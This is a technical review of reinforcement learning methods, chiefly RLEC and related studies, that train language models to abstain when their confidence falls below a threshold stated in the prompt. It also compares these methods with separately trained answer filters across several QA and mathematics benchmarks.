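He and colleagues counted the types of group during training, with eight responses per prompt. Groups with three different rewards were rare and became rarer. Groups with a single reward eventually dominated, and most of the others had two. Some of this is expected in any training run, because a model that settles on a policy gives the same kind of response each time. Even a model that followed thresholds perfectly would produce many groups with one reward. But the informative groups were already scarce before the model had learned anything about thresholds.

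In theory, larger groups should help. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, answers wrongly 15% of the time and abstains 5% of the time, about 23% of groups of eight will contain all three outcomes, compared with 51% of groups of 16. He and colleagues therefore doubled the group size to 16 and kept everything else about Explicit Risk Thresholding the same, including the division. This roughly doubled the compute needed to generate responses.

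This training did not work. On a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them, groups with all three rewards still disappeared quickly, and later in training most groups had only one. On mathematics problems, more groups kept all three rewards, but the model still abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold.

He and colleagues conclude that sampling more responses can't replace the lost signal. The HotpotQA result fits this conclusion well, but the mathematics result is harder to reconcile with it. More of the informative groups survived there, so the model's response to the threshold should have improved at least a little. Perhaps the many groups with two rewards, which push toward the same behavior at every threshold, outweighed the informative ones, or perhaps the division wasn't the only obstacle.

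### Random thresholds or lost signal?

He and colleagues first checked that the failure was real. They trained their own version of Explicit Risk Thresholding, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. On held-out questions from both sets, the abstention rates at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% stayed almost identical throughout training. Training made five passes through the 30,000 examples at 256 prompts per step. That is nearly 600 steps, about ten times as many as the original experiment reported, so stopping too early can't be the whole explanation. The failure also occurred with a different prompt, which stated the threshold without any points.

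The most useful comparison is a run that kept the random thresholds and the penalty of t/(1−t) but left out the division. The abstention rates at the three thresholds separated fairly early in this run, which suggests that random thresholds alone did not make the problem too noisy to learn. When He and colleagues put the division back into their revised method, which makes one model follow many thresholds, the rates merged again. Each setting had only one training run, but the two results agree with each other and with the algebra.

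The abstention rate fluctuated sharply in the run without the division. This suggests that Wu and colleagues were right that noise can disrupt training but wrong that it did so in Explicit Risk Thresholding. In a group of eight, the division keeps every advantage between −2.65 and +2.65, however large the penalty, so enormous penalties could not have dominated the updates there. The division prevented that kind of instability but also erased the threshold. Without the division, prompts with high thresholds can produce much larger updates than other prompts.

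Other work also points to both effects. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a similar distortion in models trained to forecast events. The experiments used two scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by stating its true probability. Under both rules, dividing by the standard deviation made the stated probabilities steadily worse, mostly by making them too extreme, while the share of correct top picks stayed about the same. *GDPO* (2026) reports a failure without the division, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of the model's responses had the correct format with the division and 0% without it.

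Developers had little reason to notice the lost signal before anyone put thresholds in prompts. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the gap between the two rewards is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information. Variants of GRPO already differed on this step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. He et al. trained models on a right-or-wrong reward both ways and got almost the same accuracy over eight benchmarks, 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without.

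### Removing the division is not always enough

Three results suggest that the division does not fully explain the failure. In one, He and colleagues themselves trained a model without the division on the bounded penalty scale, where a correct answer earns 1−t and an error loses t. The model's abstention rates at different thresholds again nearly overlapped.

They attribute this to the absence of a reward gap that depends on the threshold, but that is only partly right. On this scale, a correct answer always earns 1 more than an error, so t drops out of groups that contain only answers. However, an abstention earns t more than an error, and a correct answer earns 1−t more than an abstention. In the group of four errors and four abstentions, an error's advantage is −0.05 at t = 0.1 and −0.45 at t = 0.9. The training signal therefore depends on t, and it puts the break-even point in the right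 place. A better explanation is that the signal is too weak, since the push toward abstaining at t = 0.9 is a tenth of what it is on the original scale.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used the same bounded scale without the division and also saw little response. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, their model's coverage of TriviaQA questions fell by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control model whose reward ignored the threshold. They point out that when every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the average alone cancels t on this scale. A model that rarely abstains therefore gets almost no information about the threshold, with or without the division.

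The third result is the best evidence for something like the original explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on all five penalties, using Dr. GRPO and the original reward scale, so no division could have cancelled the penalty. Yet the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest. They suspect that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training, which is close to what Wu and colleagues had proposed.

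Still, the model's response to the threshold was in the right order, though small, and the run was also limited by a weak incentive to read the penalty and by stopping at 150 steps. In the experiments by He and colleagues, behavior at the 90% threshold separated from behavior at the lower ones about halfway through a run of nearly 600 steps, and with one intermediate reward scale the separation took about 400 steps.

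The evidence therefore favors lost signal as the reason Explicit Risk Thresholding showed no response to t. Noise, weak rewards and short training better explain the faint responses that remain when the division is removed. Nobody has yet repeated the original recipe with only the division removed. The closest run used a different starting model and prompt, and it capped thresholds at 90%, which keeps the penalty at 9 or below. With thresholds up to 100%, one prompt in a hundred would carry a penalty above 99 and nothing would limit its effect on the update, so noise might become the main problem.

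## A revised reward that made one model follow many thresholds

After tracing the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to the division by the spread, He and colleagues built a training method without that division, called Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC). Every prompt still states a threshold, and every reward still applies a matching penalty. A second change keeps the largest penalties from outweighing the rest. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and a larger share of the answers it gave were right.

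### The training procedure

Each training step covers 256 questions. For each question, the training program does the following:

1. It draws a threshold t. In 10% of cases t is 0. Otherwise the program picks a number evenly between 0 and 0.9 and rounds it to two decimal places.
2. It puts t into the prompt, which tells the model to work through the problem step by step, assess its confidence honestly, and give a final answer only if it is at least t confident. If it is less confident, the model should write "I am not sure" in place of the answer.
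3. It samples eight responses of up to 4,096 tokens each.
4. It gives a correct answer a reward of (1−t)^b, an abstention 0, and an error −t(1−t)^(b−1).
5. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The difference is the response's advantage.

The *stability coefficient* b rises in equal steps from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. When b is 0, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −t/(1−t) for an error, as in Explicit Risk Thresholding. When b is 1, the reward is 1−t for a correct answer and −t for an error, as in the bounded penalty scale.

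The prompts with t = 0 amount to ordinary right-or-wrong grading, so the model keeps practicing how to answer everything when asked to.

RLEC's prompt differs from those of earlier attempts in two ways. It doesn't mention points, so the model can learn the penalty for an error only from the rewards. It also has the model decide whether to answer after working through the problem, when the model can judge whether its solution is coherent. Moon's fine-tuned models had to choose between an answer and "I don't know" at the first word.

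### The same break-even point for every b

Changing the rewards during training would be a problem if it also changed which questions the model should answer. It doesn't. If q is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is

q(1−t)^b − (1−q) · t(1−t)^(b−1).

Taking out the common factor (1−t)^(b−1) leaves q(1−t) − (1−q)t in the brackets, and the two qt terms cancel, so the expected reward is

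(1−t)^(b−1) · (q−t).

The factor in front is positive for any t below 1, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q exceeds t, whatever b is. Methods that adjust the reward for abstaining during training lack this property.

| | t = 0.5, b = 0 | t = 0.5, b = 1 | t = 0.9, b = 0 | t = 0.9, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | −1 | −0.5 | −9 | −0.9 |
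| Expected reward for answering, q = 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Correct answer minus error | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Abstention minus error | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 |

The derivation treats a response on its own, but training compares it with seven others. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, proved that subtracting the group average leaves the break-even point where it was, for groups of any size. If a model answers a question correctly with probability c and wrongly with probability w, and abstains the rest of the time, the average advantage of an abstention in a group of G responses is

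(G−1)/G · (λw − c).

An abstention's average advantage is positive exactly when the share of correct attempts, c/(c+w), is below λ/(1+λ), which equals t. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so 75% of its attempts are correct. In a group of eight, an abstention has an average advantage of −0.35 at t = 0.5 and +1.05 at t = 0.9. RLEC multiplies each number by (1−t)^b, which can't change its sign.

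For a perfect learner, then, b would make no difference. A real model uses the same weights for every threshold, and b determines how much each threshold counts in the updates to those weights. The gap between the rewards for a correct answer and an error is

(1−t)^b + t(1−t)^(b−1) = (1−t)^(b−1).

At b = 0 this gap is 1/(1−t), so it grows from 1 at t = 0 to 10 at t = 0.9. At b = 1 the gap is 1 at every threshold, so the threshold affects the update only through groups that contain an abstention. A group of four correct answers and four errors, for example, produces advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 whether the threshold in the prompt is 10% or 90%.

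At b = 0 the signal is much stronger, but the large penalties can make the updates erratic. He and colleagues start at b = 0 so that the model learns to tell thresholds apart, then move toward b = 1 to steady training. By then the model already abstains on many questions, so more of its groups should contain abstentions, whose reward depends on the threshold.

### Abstention from 10% to 90%

The main experiments started from two models that had only been pretrained, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Both were then trained on the 30,000 DAPO-Math and HotpotQA questions used in the reproduction of Explicit Risk Thresholding. He and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks at ten thresholds, from 0 to 90%.

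Across the benchmarks, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% at t = 0.1 to about 49% at t = 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%. Declining questions at random would have left accuracy at about 68%, so the model was declining questions it was more likely to get wrong. It also declined some that it would have got right, a drawback discussed in a later section.

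Three comparison models hardly responded to the threshold. One was trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, one with TruthRL's fixed penalty, and one with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. All of them received RLEC's prompt at thresholds above 0, so the wording of the instruction can't account for the difference.

RLEC also avoided the needless refusals that Wu and colleagues had seen at t = 0. At that setting, the 4B model answered 57.4% of all test questions correctly, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. The 30B model answered 64.1% correctly, compared with 64.0%. Chen and Li had warned that penalties can stop a weak model from improving, because a model that stops attempting hard problems gets no more practice at them. In their simplified model of training with a penalty of 1, a learner that solves 20% of its attempts recovers only if it attempts more than 36% of problems at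 the start. RLEC may avoid this problem because a tenth of its prompts carry no penalty for an attempt and many others carry only a small one, though nobody has tested that explanation.

At t = 0.9, the 4B model's accuracy was 81%, still 9 points below the threshold in the prompt. He and colleagues measure such failures with average overconfidence. For each of the ten thresholds, they count how many points accuracy among answered questions falls below t, or zero if the model reaches t, and then average the results. The 4B model's average overconfidence was 1.3 points, or 13 points in total. About 9 of those come from t = 0.9, and most of the rest probably come from t = 0.8.

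This test is lenient at low thresholds. A model that is right 68% of the time passes at every threshold up to 60% even if it ignores the threshold in the prompt. The test also uses averages, and He and colleagues do not report whether the model's decisions on a given question were consistent across thresholds. Moon did this by checking that no question declined at one threshold was answered at a higher one. He and colleagues use the abstention rates to build a rough profile of the 30B model's confidence, treating the rate at threshold t as the share of questions on which confidence is below t. They say that this profile describes overall behavior and does not assume a single underlying confidence for each response.

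He and colleagues describe RLEC as the first method to successfully train a single language model to follow explicit confidence targets. This claim seems right for reinforcement learning with a stated threshold, though Cheng and colleagues had already fine-tuned one model to follow ten levels of strictness.

### Which changes made the difference

He and colleagues trained several variants of the 4B model, each with one part of the recipe changed. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly at t = 0, the average shortfall, and the average score over the ten thresholds. The score uses the bounded penalty scale, so a model that never answered would score 0.

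| Training | Did thresholds separate? | Correct at t = 0 | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right-or-wrong reward | No | 58.2% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| b fixed at 0 | Yes, early but unsteadily | 57.0% | 1.0 | 0.222 |
| b fixed at 0.5 | Yes, after about 400 steps | 57.2% | 0.8 | 0.222 |
| b fixed at 1 | No | 58.3% | 2.9 | 0.198 |
| b rising steadily from 0 to 1 (RLEC) | Yes, about halfway through | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
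| b rising along a sine curve | Yes | 56.6% | 2.2 | 0.204 |
| Learning rate lowered over time | Yes | 56.7% | 1.1 | 0.219 |

He and colleagues did each of these training runs, and each run with the larger model, only once, citing a lack of computing power. They sampled several responses to each test question, which reduces the noise in measuring a finished model but doesn't show how much the model would have differed after a second training run.

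Although each configuration was run only once, several runs support the central finding. Five versions of the 4B model that omitted the division and kept b below 1 for at least part of training learned to distinguish thresholds, and so did the 30B model. Restoring the division eliminated this ability.

Independent work by Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), *EchoSpec*, supports the same conclusion about the division. They trained search agents, models that look up documents before answering, with a penalty for errors, and proved that the division cancels this penalty in groups of errors and abstentions. With the division and a penalty of only 0.1, which calls for an answer whenever the chance of success exceeds 9%, their agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. When they only subtracted the average, changing the penalty moved behavior consistently in one direction. Their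 agents never saw a threshold in the prompt, so the experiment supports only one component of RLEC.

The case for gradually raising b is much weaker. Fixing b at 0 or at 0.5 gave a smaller shortfall and a higher score. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it kept more of the model's ability to answer at t = 0, but its lead there was only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. When each benchmark counts equally, the lead grows to 0.9 and 0.8 points, but roughly half or more of that comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Another training run could easily reverse a ranking based on so few questions. The schedule also separated the thresholds earlier than b = 0.5 and more steadily than b = 0, which would matter in a shorter run.

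The score in the last column is also a weaker measure of threshold-following than it seems. With b fixed at 1, the model behaved almost identically at 10%, 50% and 90% on held-out questions from the training sources, yet it scored 0.198, about two thirds of the way from the ordinary model's 0.167 to RLEC's 0.214. A model can gain that much with one fixed level of caution, because declining the questions it will probably get wrong raises its score at most of the thresholds in the test. Evidence that RLEC follows the number in the prompt therefore has to come from how its behavior changes with that number.

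### Steps of one percentage point

He and colleagues tested how finely a user could adjust the model by running it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at thresholds 0.01 apart, up to 0.95. They sampled 1,024 responses to each problem at each threshold. AIME suits this test because the model can solve some of the problems but far from all of them.

The abstention rate rose steadily with the threshold, even between settings as close as 0.01 and 0.02, apart from small reversals that He and colleagues attribute to sampling noise. Accuracy among answered questions generally rose too, and was usually at or above the stated threshold. At low thresholds, the model withheld many wrong answers while the share of correct answers barely changed.

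Training separate models gives much coarser control. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports five versions of TruthRL, each with a different reward for abstaining. When an abstention earned −1, the same as an error, the models answered almost everything. When that reward was raised to −0.9, which implies a threshold of 5%, coverage dropped suddenly. Further increases, up to a reward of 0 and an implied threshold of 50%, left coverage at similar levels. TruthRL uses GRPO, which suggests that these runs kept the division by the spread. If so, a reward gap of 0.1 would count as much as a gap of 1, which would explain the pattern.

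However, the model had already seen most of the thresholds in RLEC's AIME test during training. Training drew t uniformly and rounded it to two decimals, so each value from 0.01 to 0.90 came up on about 300 of the 30,000 questions in every pass. The fine steps show that the model learned a smooth scale from dense examples, but not that it could interpolate across a range of thresholds it had never seen, which Moon's two-threshold model failed to do.

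Only thresholds above 0.90 were absent from training. In that range, the abstention rate, the accuracy, and the shares of correct and wrong responses continued their trends without a sudden change. This is encouraging, since Moon's model became erratic when a threshold fell outside its training range. But the range is only 5 points wide, and the test covered a single subject close to the training data. The matching penalty also roughly doubles across the range, from 9 to 19, so a model could answer too often at 0.95 while its curves still looked smooth. A stricter test would leave out a wider range during training, for example every threshold between 0.40 and 0.60, and check whether the model behaves correctly there.

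The smooth curves are also averages over about a thousand responses per problem, while a user normally gets only one. If the model's probability of answering a problem falls gradually from 80% to 20% as the threshold rises, the average moves in the right direction, but any single response may still break the rule.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The eight benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble the training data. GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME consist of mathematics problems, like half of the training set, and the HotpotQA test questions come from the same modified collection as the other half. The science questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA cover subjects absent from training, though step-by-step reasoning helps with them too. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified mostly test whether a model remembers facts, with no document to consult. The training set had no questions of this kind, because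 its HotpotQA questions came with paragraphs to read.

In the table, "ordinary" is the 4B model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

| Benchmark | RLEC 4B: correct at t = 0 | Shortfall in points: ordinary | RLEC 4B | RLEC 30B | Score: ordinary | RLEC 4B | RLEC 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MATH-500 | 71% | 2.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
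| AIME 2024 | 20% | 25.8 | 9.0 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 36% | 17.5 | 15.7 | 7.2 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14% | 29.2 | 25.9 | 20.9 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 5% | 38.9 | 38.1 | 36.8 | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The method worked well on familiar subjects. The 4B model got 71% of the MATH-500 problems right when it had to answer all of them, and its shortfall was zero, so at least 90% of its answers were right when the prompt asked for 90%. Its shortfall of 9 points on AIME is probably an artifact of the scoring. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every target up to 80% and then declined every problem at 90% would get an average shortfall of exactly 9 points. Declining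 every problem at 90% may well be the right decision for a model that can solve only a fifth of them.

The behavior can carry over to a new subject, as it did on the science questions in MMLU-Pro. If the 4B model fell short only at the 80% and 90% thresholds, its accuracy there averaged about 78%, well above its 67% when forced to answer every question. On GPQA, a harder science test, a similar calculation gives the 4B model about 39% at the thresholds it missed, compared with 36% when forced to answer, so it barely distinguished the questions it should decline. The 30B model did better on GPQA, with about 57% compared with 47%.

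SimpleQA Verified was the clearest failure. Averaged over the thresholds from 10% to 90%, only about 8% of the 4B model's answers were right, against 5% when it had to answer everything. It scored better than the ordinary model, but mostly because it answered less often, since both models had nearly the same accuracy on the questions they answered. Refusing more questions at random would have had much the same effect. Its score was still negative, so it would have done better by never answering. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the 4B model's score was negative on three of the eight benchmarks, and the 30B model's was negative on two.

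He and colleagues observe that errors on such tests often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves less room for the threshold to separate solvable questions from unsolvable ones. Missing knowledge explains why the model gets few questions right but not why it answers them, since "I am not sure" is the correct response to a question about an unknown fact at nearly any threshold. More likely, the model never practiced judging its own memory. During training, it could recognize a doubtful answer by faulty working or a missing paragraph, but neither sign is present when it half-remembers a name. Adding factual questions without documents to the training set would test this explanation.

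The larger model didn't solve the problem. On SimpleQA Verified it still fell 37 points short on average, and its score was slightly worse than the smaller model's. Its average shortfall over all questions was only 0.1 points, but that average includes easier benchmarks, which mask the larger shortfalls on harder ones.

A further experiment with the 30B model suggests that its decisions to answer or abstain depend on what it can do, at least in mathematics. He and colleagues trained and tested a version that could write up to about 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Its accuracy on AIME at t = 0 rose from 27% to 39%. On held-out DAPO-Math problems, it abstained less at a threshold of 90%, as it should if more of its answers had become reliable. It still abstained more at high thresholds than at low ones.

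### One wording and short answers

RLEC used a single wording of the instruction throughout training and testing, and He and colleagues report no test of another. This is a serious gap, because a request for brevity easily undid the caution of Moon's fine-tuned models. The RLEC model could be more robust, since it learned from its own responses over nearly 600 steps and reasons before it decides, or less robust, if a request for brevity cut that reasoning short. It is also unclear how well the model would follow a threshold written as "three chances in four" instead of a decimal, or one stated at the start of a long conversation.

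Every training question also had a short answer that a program could check, such as a number or a name, and abstaining meant writing one fixed phrase. A paragraph of medical advice may contain ten claims, some sound and some doubtful, so a single choice between answering and declining doesn't suit it. RLEC's reward gives no credit for answering the sound part and flagging the rest.

No one had published an independent replication of RLEC or a reply to it by early December 2026, about six weeks after its release. Other groups can repeat the runs with new random seeds and prompts because He and colleagues have published their code. Terven and colleagues ran the closest outside test. They scored their control model as if every prompt had asked for 75%, to isolate the effect of matching the reward to the request.

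## A small controlled comparison of training the model and training an answer filter

A trained model that abstains more at 85% than at 65% may have learned this from its rewards, or it may only be reacting to the larger number in the prompt. Terven and colleagues designed an experiment that separates these explanations. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B in four ways. One version saw varying thresholds in its prompts but always received rewards as if the threshold were 75%. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a separate filter to decide which of its answers to show.

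The training questions came from TriviaQA, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. The main tests used two thresholds absent from training, 65% and 85%, on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions. The model had to reply with a brief answer or "IDK", without working through the question first. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched a listed answer, ignoring small formatting differences.

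### Four versions of the reward

All four versions used the bounded penalty scale. Terven and colleagues compared each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing the difference by the spread of the rewards.

| Version | Responses compared with each other | Thresholds in the prompts for each question | Threshold used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 4 | One, repeated three times | The one in the prompt |
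| Single threshold | 8 | One, repeated three times | The one in the prompt |
| Matched reward | 8 | 60%, 75% and 90%, once each | The one in the prompt |
| Fixed reward | 8 | 60%, 75% and 90%, once each | Always 75% |

Everything else was the same, including the questions, their order and the number of sampled responses. The top two rows differ only in group size. The single-threshold and matched-reward versions differ both in whether the model is trained on each question at every threshold and in the mix of thresholds within each update, so that comparison is harder to interpret.

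The last two rows provide the cleanest test of whether the model uses the threshold in the prompt. Because 75% is the average of the three training thresholds, a model that ignored the prompt's threshold would get the same average reward under either version. Only a model that used it could do better with the matched reward.

### Prompt effects and reward effects

Terven and colleagues trained each version three times with different random seeds. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds on TriviaQA.

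| | Coverage | Accuracy among answered | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 57.1% | −0.141 |
| Small groups | 27.5% | 71.3% | −0.009 |
| Single threshold | 31.0% | 74.3% | −0.001 |
| Matched reward | 27.6% | 77.9% | +0.009 |
| Fixed reward | 46.3% | 69.0% | −0.027 |

The matched reward scored 0.036 points per question above the fixed reward, but the 99% interval runs from −0.022 to +0.084, and the fixed reward did better with one of the three seeds. The other two planned comparisons between versions gave differences of about 0.01. Their intervals also include zero, and in each comparison one seed gave a difference in the opposite direction.

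Even if the gain of 0.036 is real, it doesn't show that the model learned to follow the threshold. Raising t from 65% to 85% cut coverage by only about two percentage points with either reward. The fixed reward didn't favor abstaining more at 85%, so the drop under that reward must have come from how the model already responded to the prompt. The matched reward didn't measurably increase the drop.

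The matched-reward model scored higher because it was more cautious at both thresholds. Per 100 questions, it gave about 10.4 fewer correct answers and 8.3 fewer wrong ones than the fixed-reward model. At an average threshold of 75%, those correct answers would have earned 2.6 points and the wrong ones would have lost 6.2. The net gain of 3.6 points accounts for the whole difference in score.

A wider range of thresholds gives weak evidence of a reward effect. On a fixed set of 200 TriviaQA questions, raising t from 60% to 95% cut coverage from 29.8% to 24.5% with the matched reward, from 46.3% to 43.0% with the fixed reward, and from 78% to 75% in the untrained model. These are relative falls of 18%, 7% and 4%. With so few questions, the differences could easily be noise.

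All four versions learned to abstain selectively. Accuracy among answered questions rose to between 69% and 78%, whereas random refusal would have left it at about 57%. The large drop in coverage is also expected given the rewards. An untrained model that is right 57% of the time loses points on average at a typical training threshold of 75%, and Che and colleagues predict that a model in this situation will drift toward abstaining on everything. Average coverage stayed well above zero here, but the runs were short.

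An earlier experiment by the same group gave a similar result. Training with rewards matched to the threshold scored 0.167 points per question higher on TriviaQA than training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, but it did not clearly beat training with a fixed penalty. The thresholds in that experiment's prompts averaged 71.7%, while the fixed penalty was set for 75%. The newer design removed this mismatch.

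### A short run with a weak signal

Each reinforcement learning run covered 504 questions and 12,096 sampled responses. Terven and colleagues halved the planned number of questions before running any tests, because a timing check projected that the original plan would take 89 hours of computing, over their target of 80. By comparison, He and colleagues trained RLEC on about 1.2 million responses, roughly 100 times as many.

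More training might not have helped, because this reward is the same as the b = 1 form of the reward in RLEC, which failed to separate thresholds even in a full-length run. The connection is an inference, since neither paper cites the other, and the two experiments differ in model, subject and prompt. But it suggests that Terven and colleagues tested the matched reward in a form that gives the model little to learn from, so their result is weak evidence against matching the reward to the threshold in general. They conclude only that the comparisons neither establish a consistent gain nor show the versions to be equivalent.

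### How the answer filter works

The filter leaves the answering model unchanged. Terven and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. The original model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times under an instruction not to abstain. It chose the most probable words once and sampled with some randomness the other three times, which produced 8,000 answers.
2. A program marked each answer right or wrong.
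3. A second copy of the model, with its own LoRA adapter, learned to predict those marks. It read a question and a proposed answer, and training adjusted the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". It never saw the reference answers.
4. Another 500 questions served to calibrate the predictions. If z is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "True" and "False", the estimated chance of being correct is 1/(1+e^−(αz+β)). The calibration chose α and β so that the estimates fitted the marks as well as possible.

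When a user asks a question, the original model answers it and the filter estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The system shows the answer if the estimate exceeds t and otherwise returns "IDK".

This threshold is external, so the answering model doesn't have to follow an instruction or even receive the number. The decisions are consistent by construction because each answer has one estimate, so any answer that passes at 90% also passes at 50%. However, every answer needs an extra scoring step.

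Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had already trained adapters to predict whether answers were correct, and found that about 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat simpler methods. To see what such an adapter learns, they replaced the model's answers with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so that the adapter could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, though much worse than with the real answers. In another test, Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Such a filter therefore seems to combine a sense of which questions are hard with some ability to check an answer, and neither requires a model to have special knowledge of itself.

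### More answers and fewer errors on TriviaQA

Terven and colleagues compared the learned filter with one that needed less compute, which used the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions. Both filters scored the same answers, so any difference in results came from which answers they showed.

| Test set and threshold | P(True) filter: coverage | Accuracy among answered | Points per question | Learned filter: coverage | Accuracy among answered | Points per question |
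|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% | 77.0% | +0.048 | 41% | 83.8% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% | 100% | +0.000 | 20.9% | 88.7% | +0.008 |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21.2% | 36.8% | −0.060 | 14.7% | 54.3% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% | 0% | −0.002 | 4.3% | 66.2% | −0.008 |

On TriviaQA, the learned filter raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%. Over both thresholds together, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The score rose by 0.018 points per question, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026, and rose with all three seeds. But the seeds shared the same 8,000 answers and the same calibration questions, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would change with a fresh set of either.

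The result at 65% is the clearest evidence that the learned filter selected better, because the two filters showed almost the same number of answers and a larger share of the learned filter's answers were right. Nearly all the extra coverage came at 85%, where the P(True) filter showed only two of its 2,000 answers.

The extra training labels alone don't explain the improvement. Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 labels to refit the P(True) scores, and the result was almost identical to the simpler filter. Refitting could stretch or shift the scores but couldn't change the order of the answers, as the learned filter did. When one correct and one incorrect TriviaQA answer were picked at random, the learned filter scored the correct one higher 85% of the time, compared with 78% for P(True).

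The filter that needs less compute scored higher than the matched-reward model (+0.024 against +0.009) because it followed the threshold better. The model answered more questions (27.6% against 20.2%) with about the same accuracy, but it gave almost as many answers at the 85% threshold as at the 65% threshold. The filter gave nearly all its answers at 65%, where an accuracy of 77% earns points, while the same accuracy loses points at 85%.

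The learned filter was trained on about four times as many questions and with a different method, so these scores don't show that filters are better than reinforcement learning. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares methods more fairly, at equal coverage, across three models and three sets of factual questions. With TruthRL's standard reward, an average of 26.9% of the answers given were wrong. With an external filter on the untrained models, based on how well ten sampled answers agreed in meaning, the average was 31.3%.

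TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. The untrained model would have wrongly answered about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined and 85% of those the filter declined, so the two methods were about equally good at choosing what to decline. Training the models for accuracy alone and then adding a filter based on their internal activity gave an error rate of 26.0%, slightly below TruthRL's. The researchers trained and tested on the same set of questions each time, so the results don't show how well either approach works on a new set.

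### Overconfidence on NQ-Open

On NQ-Open, the learned filter raised the average score from −0.031 to −0.012, still below the always-abstain baseline. All four reinforcement learning versions also scored below zero, and the best, which used the matched reward, scored −0.023.

On the new questions, the filter's coverage fell and its accuracy rose when the threshold went from 65% to 85%. But its estimates were too high, since only 66% of the answers it showed at the 85% threshold counted as correct.

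Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA and made no changes for NQ-Open. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found the same kind of overconfidence in question-answering models tested on unfamiliar data. Training the calibrator on some unfamiliar questions helped, even when they came from a different source than the test questions.

Variety in the training data may also explain why Kapoor and colleagues reported better transfer. They trained on about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets, and their estimates worked about as well on social science questions, which were almost absent from the training data, as on other subjects. The filter for Qwen3-14B was trained only on TriviaQA. Nobody has yet retrained it on a broader mixture to see whether its score on NQ-Open becomes positive.

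### Correct answers marked wrong

Some of the shortfall on NQ-Open may come from the grading. After the main tests, Terven and colleagues had 150 responses reviewed, 75 from each dataset. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response, and one person checked every label without seeing the grading program's mark or which method had produced the response.

The program had marked 62 of the 150 responses as wrong. The reviewer judged 40 of those correct, 19 wrong and 3 unclear, and agreed with the program on every response it had marked correct or counted as an abstention. All the mistakes the reviewer found were therefore correct answers marked as wrong. The sample was chosen to cover different combinations of marks and filter decisions, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole test. The reviewer also worked alone and could see the reference answers.

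Other studies found the same problem, especially with Natural Questions. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) had people regrade answers to 301 NQ-Open questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was prompted with example questions and scored 34% by exact matching and 76% by human judgment. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), GPT-4 scored 62% by matching and 80% by human judgment on Natural Questions, compared with 82% and 87% on TriviaQA. A filter moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open can therefore appear to lose more accuracy than it does.

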